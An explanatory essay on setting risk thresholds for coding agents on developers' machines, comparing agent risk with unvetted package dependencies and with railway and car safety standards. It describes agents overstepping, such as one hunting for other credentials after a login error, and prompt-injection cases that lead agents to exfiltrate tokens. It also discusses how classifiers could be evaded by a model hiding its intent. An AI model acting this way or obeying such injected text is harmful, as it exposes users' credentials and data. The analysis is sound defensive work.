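# Setting Acceptable Risk Thresholds for AI Agent Actions on User Machines

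## What can a coding agent do on a user's machine, and where does a risk threshold apply?

A coding agent is an AI model that carries out software tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands on a computer. Well-known agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run directly on a developer's own machine, where a wrong command can delete work, expose a password or break a service that other people rely on. No safeguard can eliminate this risk and still leave the agent useful, so the agent's maker, an employer or the developer has to set a risk threshold, which is a limit on how much risk to allow. One proposal for setting the threshold uses as its benchmark a risk developers already take when they install software packages that nobody on their project has checked.

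### The loop, and the powers behind it

The model in a coding agent only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns their output, which the model uses to write the next command. In an example from Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, a user asks the agent to "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. A longer task may take dozens of steps. Nobody can list them in advance because each depends on the result of the last, so a developer who makes the request approves a goal without knowing which commands the agent will run to reach it.

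The harness runs under the account of whoever started it, and operating systems mostly grant permissions by account, so the agent's commands can generally do whatever that user can. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." For a developer, this usually includes access to the keys that log in to company servers, cloud credentials, every personal file on the disk, and an open internet connection. Engineers call everything that one action could damage or expose its blast radius, and on a developer's machine it often extends well beyond the machine itself. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can undo a bad edit, but it has no equivalent for changes to a remote database or a live deployment.

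### Ways of governing the agent's actions

The simplest control is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the screen shows the command and a short description, and the user accepts or refuses. A prompt can stop anything that an attentive and knowledgeable person would recognise as wrong, but reviewing prompts uses up attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop reading what they approve. The 93% figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, because most proposed commands are harmless and a perfectly careful reviewer would approve most of them too. A more useful measure is how often users approve dangerous commands.

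A user who tires of prompts can store an allow rule. Choosing "don't ask again" for the command that runs a project's tests, for example, allows that command in every later session in that repository. But such rules match the text of a command, which doesn't reliably show what the command will do. The test command runs whatever the project's test files contain, and the agent can edit those files. Rules that forbid commands have the same weakness. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule against "git push", the command that uploads code to a shared repository, does not block the same push with an option between "git" and "push". Users also write rules that are far too broad. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had rules allowing every command beginning with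 "python", which amounts to allowing any program.

In a sandbox, the operating system confines the agent's commands to certain folders and network addresses, whatever the commands are. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox must restrict both, because an agent with free network access could send out the user's keys, and an agent with free file access could use it to escape the sandbox and regain network access. The agent can work within these limits without asking for permission, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* credits the sandbox with an 84% cut in permission prompts.

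A sandbox takes work to set up and removes some capability, since some tools fail when they cannot reach the network or write outside the project. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* page. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and, when on, covers only shell commands; the agent's own file tools and any add-on servers run outside it. A sandbox also does not protect what is inside its boundary. In a case that an outside researcher disclosed to Anthropic, a malicious file caused the company's Cowork product to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox had to allow for the product to work.

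An approval classifier is a second AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of the user. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and most new interactive sessions now start in it. According to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks by default downloading and running code from the internet, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, changing live services, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Consent must be specific, so a user who asks the agent to "clean up the repo" has not authorised it to overwrite the shared history. Auto mode is also designed to allow some actions, including installing any package the project already lists, even though it blocks code fetched from the web in other ways.

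OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has a narrower scope and examines only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 10,000 agent actions produced 720 reviews and 7 refusals. The agent found a safer route after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. In manual mode, all 720 reviews would have interrupted the user. In exchange for fewer interruptions, users accept some delay, some work describing which servers and repositories to trust, and occasional blocks on harmless commands. They also accept a miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or model, lets through.

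Bypass mode removes both the prompts and the classifier. A few checks survive in Claude Code, such as a prompt before a recognised command to delete the whole home directory, but Anthropic states that the mode offers no protection against hijacking or unintended actions and recommends it only inside isolated environments. The mode is appealing because it doesn't interrupt the user. In his talk *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison said that it feels like a completely different product. He gave an agent a stubborn installation problem, had breakfast, and came back to a solution after 40 minutes and three further prompts. He also argued that nobody should use the mode outside a sandbox.

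Trębacz and colleagues observe that frustrated users switch to full access, write sweeping allow rules or approve commands they don't understand. A stricter control can therefore leave people less safe if enough of them turn it off, so a threshold must be set with the settings people will actually use in mind.

### Four causes of harm

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, where the agent, trying to finish its task, takes a step the user did not authorise. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through its work and, without asking, began searching configuration files for another credential that might work.

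The second is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how much its action will affect. For example, it might delete a database that it thinks is a disposable test copy but that a whole team shares.

The third is prompt injection, in which someone tries to turn an agent against its user by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Willison reproduces an example by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. A web page contains a request for "help debugging" that tells the agent to search the machine's settings for access tokens, then open a web address with the tokens written into it. If the agent complies, whoever runs the site at that address receives the tokens.

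The last cause is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic described auto mode, it wrote that it did not see this in practice but tested every model for it. Classifiers may be a poor defence against such a model. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intent could make a request that looks benign, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

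Anthropic found a gap in the list during an exercise on its own staff. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The employee pasted it in. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Because the user gave the instruction, a check on whether the user wanted the action would not have detected the theft.

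The cause of a harmful action matters when setting a threshold because different causes scale differently. Mistakes and overeager actions should grow roughly with the amount of work the agent does. Attacks depend on people who pick their targets and adapt, so a rate measured in a month with few attacks may be a poor guide to the next month.

### From a miss rate to a risk

"Risk" has several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among them the probability of an unwanted event, and the probability multiplied by a measure of severity. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed something fuller, a "set of triplets":

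R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Each s is a scenario, p is its likelihood and x is its consequence. Risk in this sense is a set of possible losses with their probabilities, and Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes it by the whole probability distribution of outcomes. The expected loss, which is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability, is convenient but discards information. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $10, but few people would consider them the same risk.

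A miss rate is neither a distribution nor an expected loss. It is one factor in a product:

harm per year = actions per year × share that are dangerous × miss rate × average loss per missed action

Suppose two developers use the same classifier, which misses 17% of dangerous actions. Anthropic measured that rate on a small set of real overeager actions; the other figures here are invented. Each developer's agent submits 100,000 actions a year for review. The first developer works on a hobby project, where one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a typical accident costs $500. The classifier misses an average of 1.7 of the 10 dangerous actions, for an expected loss of $850 a year. The second developer runs the agent on company infrastructure, where one action in 1,000 is dangerous and an accident costs $20,000. The classifier misses an average of 17 of the 100 dangerous actions, for an expected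 loss of $340,000 a year, which is 400 times as much at the same miss rate.

Each control acts on a different factor in the product. A classifier lowers the miss rate, a better-behaved model lowers the share of actions that are dangerous, and a sandbox mostly lowers the average loss. Actions that skip review, such as edits inside the project folder, have a miss rate of 100% and need a separate line in the calculation. The average loss has to be calculated from the actions that get through, which may differ from the ones a reviewer catches.

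### Where the threshold enters

A risk limit needs a unit, and the choice of unit affects how risky the same agent appears. Suppose, again for illustration, that one action in a million causes a serious loss.

| Level | Assumed number of actions | Serious losses |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 1 chance in 1,000,000 |
| One session | 200 | about 1 chance in 5,000 |
| One developer for a year | 100,000 | about 1 chance in 10 |
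| A million developers for a year | 100 billion | about 100,000 losses |

Prompts and classifiers judge one command at a time, so they operate on the top row. Both companies add a cruder limit on the session. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total, and Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, interrupts the agent's turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Such limits are useful because repeated attempts raise the chance that a dangerous command gets through. If an agent tried three versions of one, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. (Similar commands probably pass or fail together, so the real figure should be lower.) However, both limits count refusals without measuring how much harm the commands could do.

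Risk per developer-year is the natural measure for someone deciding whether to use an agent, because they can compare it with other yearly risks. The total risk across all users raises the separate issue of consent. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes individual risks, which people more or less choose, from societal risks, which tend to fall on people who had no say. A developer who switches on bypass mode chooses the risk to the files on their laptop, but the customers whose records are in a database the laptop can reach have no say in the risk to those records.

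People may *accept* a risk by putting up with it, but calling the risk *acceptable* is a judgment that they are right to. When users first enter bypass mode in Claude Code, for example, they must click through a warning and take responsibility for whatever follows. The software then stores the answer and normally skips the warning in later sessions. The click shows that the user went ahead, but not whether they knew how likely harm was or had any right to accept that risk on a colleague's behalf.

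Anthropic faced this question with its own classifier. Whether the miss rate is acceptable, the company wrote, "depends on what you're comparing against". The classifier is a large improvement over bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards from a person who carefully reads every command. Both comparisons are with other ways of running the same agent, so a developer could rank all the settings correctly and still not know whether the safest one is safe enough. Judging that requires a comparison with something outside the agent.

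## Why use risks that developers already take as the benchmark?

One candidate for that outside comparison is the dependency, a software package that other people wrote and that a project downloads and runs. Developers install dependencies on the same machines where coding agents work, usually without reading the code. If they live with that risk every day, it seems odd to demand that an agent be much safer. In steps, the argument runs:

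1. Developers daily run third-party code that nobody on their project has reviewed.
2. They judge the benefit to be worth the risk.
3. An agent's commands expose the same assets as that code does.
4. People should treat like risks alike.
5. So an agent whose risk is no higher than that of unvetted dependencies is acceptable.

The argument has no standard source, but engineers state parts of it on blogs and forums, mostly while arguing for something else. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) supplies the first premise, that when a developer installs a JavaScript package with npm, the package and its direct and indirect dependencies can run code on the developer's machine through install scripts. The blog Arrange Act Assert adds that the installer checks whether it can find and fetch a package, but nothing checks whether the package's code should run on that machine with the access it gets.

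Anthropic's documentation supports the third premise by listing malicious dependencies and prompt injection together among the harms that a sandbox limits. An install script, like an agent, normally runs under the developer's account, so both can read the same keys and delete the same files.

*Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* applies the fourth premise, advising developers to vet an agent's add-on servers and rule files as they would libraries. But that advice calls for more care, whereas the five steps are an argument for tolerance. Writers who compare agents with packages tend to conclude that both need tighter control.

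The second premise is the weak one because it is about which risks developers accept, while the conclusion is about which risks are acceptable. The principle of treating like risks alike supports judging packages and agents by the same standard, but it doesn't show that the risk from packages is acceptable. If developers are wrong to run so much code they haven't read, it is equally wrong for an agent to take the same level of risk.

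Even so, the benchmark is useful because it doesn't require a figure for the yearly chance of losing their credentials that developers should tolerate. Nobody has a well-founded one. The comparison can also expose a double standard, such as when a company bans agents from its laptops but lets every employee install any package they like.

### Ceiling, permission or consistency check

People who invoke the benchmark could mean three things. As a *ceiling*, it means that no agent may be riskier than unvetted dependencies. As a *permission*, it means that any agent at or below that level of risk is acceptable, which is the claim in step 5. As a *consistency check*, it means only that people should explain why they treat the two risks differently, and it doesn't determine which agents are acceptable.

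Suppose unvetted dependencies cause one serious loss per 1,000 developer-years (an invented figure). The three readings then lead to different conclusions about a safer agent and a riskier one.

| Reading | Agent causes one loss per 2,000 developer-years | Agent causes one loss per 200 developer-years |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Does not forbid it | Forbids it, whatever the benefit |
| Permission | Approves it with no further argument | Leaves the question open |
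| Consistency check | Anyone who bans the agent but allows the packages owes a reason | Anyone who allows the agent owes a reason, such as a larger benefit |

Treating the risk of packages as a ceiling assumes that no benefit could justify more risk than packages carry. The argument doesn't state this premise, and it is hard to defend. An agent that finishes a week's work overnight is more useful than a library for formatting dates, and people ordinarily accept more risk for more benefit.

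Letting agents take the risks that developers already take depends on a verdict about packages that is still missing. It also doesn't account for how easily each risk could be reduced. *Package security defenses for AI agents* (2026) recommends that agent platforms switch off install scripts by default and make users opt in package by package. It concedes that some such defences add friction, but agents can handle friction better than humans can. If so, two risks of the same size may not deserve the same tolerance, because one is easier to reduce.

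The consistency check needs only premises 3 and 4, and it can support either loosening the standard for agents or tightening the standard for familiar risks. In a forum thread, samhita-alla asked whether developers were isolating agents before understanding the threat. cpburns2009 replied that the concern was much wider, and described building sandboxed containers for any application with third-party dependencies because the major Python and JavaScript package repositories had both carried many compromised packages recently. That developer treats similar risks alike by holding packages to the standard people want for agents.

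### Four rival benchmarks

Packages are one of several benchmarks, and the others are different ways of supervising an agent. In March 2026, Anthropic compared its classifier's miss rate with two of these, bypass mode and a careful reviewer. It intended auto mode for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, and for tasks where careful review takes more effort than the small gain in safety is worth. The blogger thezvi described auto mode as "for when you would otherwise be more unhinged" in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*.

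**Bypass mode** is the easiest standard to beat, since a classifier that blocks even a few dangerous commands improves on no check at all. It is also a realistic standard, because many people work this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some toolmakers choose something close to it on principle. According to a summary of his talk at AI Engineer (2026), Mario Zechner ships his coding agent Pi without routine approval prompts because he doesn't consider repetitive confirmations a sufficient security model.

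But the fact that many developers take a risk is poor evidence that they think it is worthwhile. Steve Yegge, a programmer quoted in Willison (2025), gave an agent access to his production systems, and it wiped a database password and locked his network. Yegge called running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid", and said that only people willing to take dangerous and stupid risks should do it. Some people who do it have judged the risk worthwhile, but it would be a serious mistake to assume that all of them have.

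A careful reviewer is the hardest standard to meet, and few people stay that careful for long. By August 2026 Anthropic had moved to a third comparison and spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode's classifier did much better than the paid testers who stood in for that user. Willison agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test.

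The average user is an awkward benchmark because the toolmaker partly shapes how well users read permission prompts, through how often the prompts appear and how clearly they describe a command. A product that tires its users with prompts lowers the standard its own classifier has to meet. Anthropic doesn't rely on that standard for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where it still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who does this, switching out of auto mode for live systems because the time saved has to be weighed against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

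Jim Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, rejects grading reviewers at all and proposes **an employee with limited credentials** as the benchmark. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, he describes a new hire called Bob, who receives accounts for the services he needs. Bob writes and runs any script he likes, and nobody reads his scripts. Each service checks his requests against a policy, such as whether he owns the file he is asking for. The company chose his permissions knowing that he might make mistakes, become disgruntled or lose his laptop. Fisher thinks agents have "the same shape", so they should get their own credentials and run freely within those limits.

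He is more nervous about a colleague who runs an agent with approval prompts than one who uses bypass mode. He reasons that the first has evidently left credentials on the machine that they don't trust the agent with, and will eventually approve something bad. This argument holds only if bypass mode leads people to separate those credentials from the agent. Someone can turn it on without changing anything else, which leaves the agent with access to all their credentials and nobody reviewing its actions.

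Separation is also hard on an ordinary computer. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Alpert (2025) observes that desktop operating systems offer no good way to share everything with an agent except the password manager, the bank and a few files of keys. Separate user accounts form a boundary, but people do all their work in one. Some developers do give an agent its own account. In *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, simplythought describes setting one up for Claude, without administrator rights and with its own keys to the cloud servers it works on.

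The employee benchmark limits what an agent can access, so it mainly limits how much damage a failure can do and sets no numerical limit on how often failures may happen. It is stricter than the dependency benchmark when applied consistently. An install script that inherits all of a developer's credentials has more access than most companies would grant a new hire, so ordinary dependencies fail Fisher's test.

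### The benchmark inside the classifier

Anthropic's classifier already applies part of the dependency benchmark by exempting packages the project lists. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the exemption's wording. The exemption covers only the standard commands that read the project's manifest (the file that lists its dependencies), and only if the agent has not edited that file during the session. It excludes packages the agent picks by name because of supply-chain risk and typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes malware under a name similar to a popular package's.

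The rule lets the agent repeat a risk that the project has already taken, but not take new ones on its own initiative. It treats a past human decision as consent, though that decision may not cover what the agent installs. Many manifests name a package without fixing its version, so the installer may fetch a release published after the developers decided to trust the package. Willison objected to the rule for this reason. On the morning he wrote, attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a popular Python package, and the exemption would not have protected a project that accepted any new version.

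A developer who runs a command by hand takes the same risk as one who has an agent run it, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that the agent makes nothing worse. That argument is sound for a single command, but it leaves open whether the developer should be running the command.

### What railways and cars chose

Regulators of older technologies have long used such comparisons. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) explains that under European rules for railway changes, an operator can show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The paper's example of comparison is the station platform, which builders have made in much the same way for over 170 years and people widely accept as safe enough.

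Van Veen writes that the method's "premise is that the current situation is safe." He had grounds to assume this for western European railways, where serious accidents were very rare. Anyone applying the method to software has to establish that the current situation with packages is also safe.

Engineers call one form of this comparison GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". It is associated with the European railway standard EN 50126, though *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) provides methods and leaves the choice of targets to others. A similar principle, GAME, is legally binding in France. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for guided transport, attributes this requirement to a 2017 decree on public transport systems such as urban rail. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) covers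 the version for automated road passenger transport. Since the new system only has to be as good overall, it can be worse in one respect if it compensates in others.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists GAMAB beside another criterion, minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM. MEM compares a new system with a background death rate instead of an older system. In its usual form the reference is the rate for children aged 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group, at about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new technical system may add at most about a twentieth of that:

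0.05 × (2 ÷ 10,000) = 1 death per 100,000 people a year

The fraction is small because each person lives among many technical systems at once, and their risks add up.

This difference between the two rules exposes a problem with step 5. GAMAB suits replacements. When a new signalling system replaces an old one of equal risk, passengers are no worse off. But a coding agent doesn't replace the packages, so the developer bears both risks. If packages cause one serious loss per 1,000 developer-years and the agent causes another, the total doubles, even though the agent exactly matches its benchmark. Under MEM's reasoning, the agent would be allowed only a fraction of the existing risk. A true GAMAB comparison would be between the agent and what it does replace, which is mostly the developer typing commands by hand. Developers also make mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder, and it would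 be useful to know how often.

Self-driving cars fit the replacement pattern better because they take over from human drivers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving asked in 2017 for a positive balance of risks compared with human driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines this as a lower risk of injury and death than when a human drives a state-of-the-art vehicle.

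The comparison has to specify the driving conditions as well as the driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that United Nations and European Union rules both use human performance as their baseline, but only the EU rules tie the comparison to the conditions each system was designed for. A motorway system may look safer than the average driver because motorways are safer than other roads. Likewise, an agent that mostly writes tests will have a better safety record than one that manages servers, regardless of how good its judgement is.

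The benchmark also depends on which human is chosen. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher bar than the average across all driving, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. The equivalent for coding agents would be a careful reviewer, whereas Anthropic's August test used the equivalent of the average driver.

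Members of the public appear to want even more safety. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave 499 people scenarios with different frequencies of traffic death, some for self-driving cars and others for human-driven ones. Each person judged only one type of car. The researchers then found the frequencies at which equal shares of each group accepted the risk. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

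Across three later studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) suggest that the high demands come partly from distrust of algorithms and partly from people's belief that they drive better than average. If the second explanation is right, many respondents were comparing the car with an inflated view of their own driving. Developers may likewise compare an agent with an idealized version of themselves who reads every prompt.

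The survey results may not transfer to coding agents. Respondents were describing a hypothetical car, whereas a quarter of Claude Code sessions began with the checks already off, so those users don't seem to be demanding five times the safety. The people whose data is on those machines might answer more like the survey respondents, but they were not surveyed in these studies.

Deaths and injuries from cars are also fairly easy to count, unlike the harms software causes. Even for cars, *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that acceptance criteria come in several forms, including deaths per year, severe accidents per year and an overall balance, and that weighing different kinds of risk against each other is contentious. For agents, an overall comparison would have to weigh a deleted week of work against a stolen customer database. Packages and agents could have the same total but differ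 sharply in how much of each harm they cause.

### Are the two risks alike?

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, most directly disputes the premise that agent risks are like the risks developers already take. In *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (2026), he argues that the risk becomes "qualitatively different" once an agent is involved, for three reasons. An agent may run dozens of commands per task with nobody reviewing each one. Text it reads can hijack it. It also works with the developer's own credentials and file permissions, so a compromised install script runs as the developer, a problem he calls trust laundering.

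To show how these combine, he imagines an attacker who publishes a package and adds one line to its instructions, advising users to download a script from a web address and run it immediately for best performance. An agent setting up the project reads the line and may follow it.

Two of his three differences are weaker than they look. Developers don't read install scripts before running them either, and a single install can run code from dependencies several layers down that the developer has never heard of. Scale greatly affects the size of the risk, but a measure per developer-year already includes it. Trust laundering isn't a different kind of risk, because an install script has the developer's permissions whether an agent or a person typed the command.

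Monperrus's remedy fits this reply. He built a check that blocks any command that downloads a script and runs it in one step. It stopped all five dangerous variants he tried and allowed two harmless commands, though he acknowledges that an agent can get past it by saving the script to disk before running it. Security engineers have warned people against the same one-step pattern for years, so the check would be just as useful on a human's commands.

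Prompt injection is the remaining difference between the risks of using an agent and the risks developers already take. Unlike an ordinary package manager, an agent reads a package's written instructions, along with web pages, error messages and bug reports, so an attacker can reach it without first getting malicious code installed. OWASP, a long-established software security foundation, devotes its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to threats that "do not exist in traditional development workflows".

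A defender of the benchmark can accept all of this and still count successful injections in the agent's total risk, because a stolen key is no more harmful when the attack began with a sentence instead of a script. That seems right about the size of the risk. But the total is useful for comparison only if the rate of successful attacks is reasonably stable, and attackers have had much less time to learn how to exploit agents than how to exploit packages.

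Monperrus also writes that agents "inherit and amplify" the existing supply-chain risks, because installing packages is part of their job. Arrange Act Assert describes the same effect, with agents cloning unfamiliar projects and running installs faster than anyone can review them. This is a bigger problem for the benchmark than his claim about kinds, because the agent's risk overlaps with the risk it is being compared to. If an agent installs every package that its user would have installed, and every resulting theft counts against the agent, it reaches the benchmark before making any mistakes of its own. If none of those thefts count, an agent that installs ten times as many packages looks no worse than one that installs none.

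A fair comparison would take the same project with and without the agent and count only the difference in losses. That difference includes losses from packages that the user would not have installed without the agent. Losses from packages that the user would have installed anyway are part of the benchmark.

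## How risky are unvetted dependencies, and did developers choose that risk?

Comparing the risk of an agent to the risk of unvetted dependencies requires an estimate of how much harm those dependencies do on their own. Security companies publish huge counts of malicious packages each year, but most of those packages never reach a working developer. Reports on individual attacks are more useful because they show how long a malicious version stayed online and sometimes how many times people downloaded it, though they rarely show how many developers were harmed.

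### From one install to a stolen key

Installing a package also installs its dependencies, and their dependencies in turn. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found that the average npm package had 2.8 direct dependencies in 2018, but about 80 counting indirect ones. A project that lists a dozen packages can easily end up with hundreds. In *Open Source Malware at the Gate*, Sonatype, which sells tools for screening packages, puts the average for a modern application at around 180 dependencies and considers it unrealistic for developers to examine each one closely.

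Many manifests don't fix versions, so projects also install new releases of these packages without anyone deciding to, unless a lockfile holds them to the exact versions it records. Anyone who gains control of a popular package can therefore publish malicious code disguised as a small bug fix and reach thousands of projects within minutes.

The ChainDrop worm spread to more than 400 npm packages in August 2026. According to Microsoft, the malicious versions typically contained a script that npm ran before it finished installing the package. The script launched a larger program, which kept running in the background on developers' workstations. This program searched environment variables, shell histories, cloud settings and the SSH keys that log a user in to remote servers, and it tried to get an access token from GitHub's command-line tool. It then used the credentials it found to log in to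 Amazon's cloud and other services, collected more secrets there, and encrypted everything and sent it to the attacker.

An ordinary install was enough to start the worm on the first developer's machine. If it stole a token for publishing on npm, it downloaded the victim's packages, inserted itself, raised each version number slightly and published them again. With a GitHub token, it could also write itself into a repository's settings for Claude and Visual Studio Code, so that a colleague who later opened the project in either tool could restart it.

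### Why the malware counts are not a risk

Sonatype identified more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025, when open-source packages were downloaded about 9.8 trillion times. ReversingLabs, another security company, counted just over 10,000. Sonatype's figures work out to one malicious package per 22 million downloads. This ratio is almost useless as a measure of risk, because a package nobody installs counts as much as one that a million people install.

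Much of Sonatype's total is spam. One campaign, IndonesianFoods, published 169,538 packages, over a third of the year's total, and most of them appeared designed to overwhelm the registry's defences. Sonatype classifies 55.9% of the packages it counted as repository abuse, such as uploads that farm crypto tokens or seek clicks on spam links. Another 27.5% are merely unwanted, such as empty packages and demos with passwords left in the code. Only 3.9%, or about 17,700 packages, steal secrets.

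Different definitions explain much of the gap between the two companies' counts, but probably not all of it. Without the abuse and unwanted categories, Sonatype would still count about 75,000 packages, seven times as many as ReversingLabs. The companies may also scan different registries or count near-identical uploads differently.

Even packages that do steal secrets often have few users. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests, gets 40,000 downloads in about four minutes. Attackers can also inflate download counts. Sonatype reports that this happened in one campaign involving code-editor extensions, where the attackers wanted to make the extensions easier to find. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads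 to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) concludes that it is impossible to say how many people have fallen victim to malicious uploads.

### Attacks on packages people already use

A more useful count would start with packages that had real users before the attack. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) uses a rule of this kind in its census of npm malware advisories. It counts a package as attacked only if the package had at least three clean releases that were already 30 days old when its first malicious release came out, and npm removed at least one of the malicious releases. This rule excludes newly created spam packages. The study also groups packages into a wave when at least three of them turn malicious within 72 hours of one another, since one worm would otherwise be counted as hundreds of separate attacks.

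The risk from each attack can be judged by how long the malicious version was online, how many installs fetched it and how many victims it had. The **Axios** attack of March 2026 has a precise timeline because the project's lead maintainer wrote a post-mortem, which *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length. The attackers posed as a company founder and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. The "update" he installed gave the attackers control of his computer and his npm account.

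The attackers published the first malicious version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Users began reporting it at around 01:00, and the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, 2 hours and 54 minutes after the first one appeared. At the usual rate of 100 million downloads a week, people and build servers would have downloaded Axios about 1.7 million times in that window, but this estimate includes downloads of older, harmless versions.

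VentureBeat (2026) reports that the first infection came 89 seconds after release. Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' computers for intrusions, reports in *axios npm Compromise* that at least 135 machines contacted the attackers' server. Huntress doesn't say how many machines it was monitoring, so this minimum count of victims can't be turned into a rate. The two available figures, 135 and 1.7 million, differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

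A week earlier, attackers had compromised **LiteLLM**, a Python package with better download data. Willison cited that compromise when he criticised the exemption in Claude Code's classifier. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the main registry for Python packages, counts over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs were taking the newest version automatically. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported a little over 40,000 downloads, but PyPI's figure is better because PyPI runs the registry.

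Some of those downloads may never have triggered the malware. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it, whereas a program had to import version 1.82.7 first. The number of downloads also isn't the number of people, because build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, may install the same packages many times a day.

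The second Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in November 2025, gives some idea of how many of the machines belong to developers. It left stolen data in GitHub repositories. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that the cloud security company Wiz traced 23% of the files to developers' machines and the rest to build servers and similar infrastructure. If LiteLLM's downloads had the same mix, developers would account for about 27,000 of the 119,000, and that would be fewer people if some downloaded it more than once. But the 23% describes files from a different attack on a different registry, so this estimate is little more than a guess.

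Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* examined about 30,000 of the repositories and identified 1,195 affected organisations, including banks and government bodies. It found cloud and build-system credentials that still worked more than 72 hours after the attack became public. This is the best count of victims for any of these attacks, but it covers only organisations, and only those that could be identified from the stolen data.

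An infection can also do much less damage than it might have. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on 11 May 2026. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* says that an outside researcher noticed within 26 minutes and the maintainers deprecated the versions within the hour. Deprecation only warns people who install a package, and npm didn't remove the files until later that evening. The software company Grafana Labs was one victim, and its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concluded that the intrusion was limited to its GitHub environment and never reached customers' production systems.

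### What yearly chance do these attacks imply?

No defensible figure for the average developer follows from these reports. When the chances are small, the calculation would be roughly:

yearly chance of loss = hijackings per year among the developer's packages × chance of installing a bad version while it is online × chance that it runs and causes a loss

The incident reports support an estimate of only the middle factor, which depends mostly on the developer's habits. For example, a project might depend on Axios and accept any new release in the same series. A "fresh" install here is one that fetches the newest allowed version, and each is assumed to happen at a random time of day.

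| Habit | Chance of installing the malicious Axios version |
|---|---|
| Lockfile, with no updates during the attack | 0 |
| Waits three days before taking any new version | 0 |
| One fresh install a week | about 1.7% |
| One fresh install a day | about 12% |
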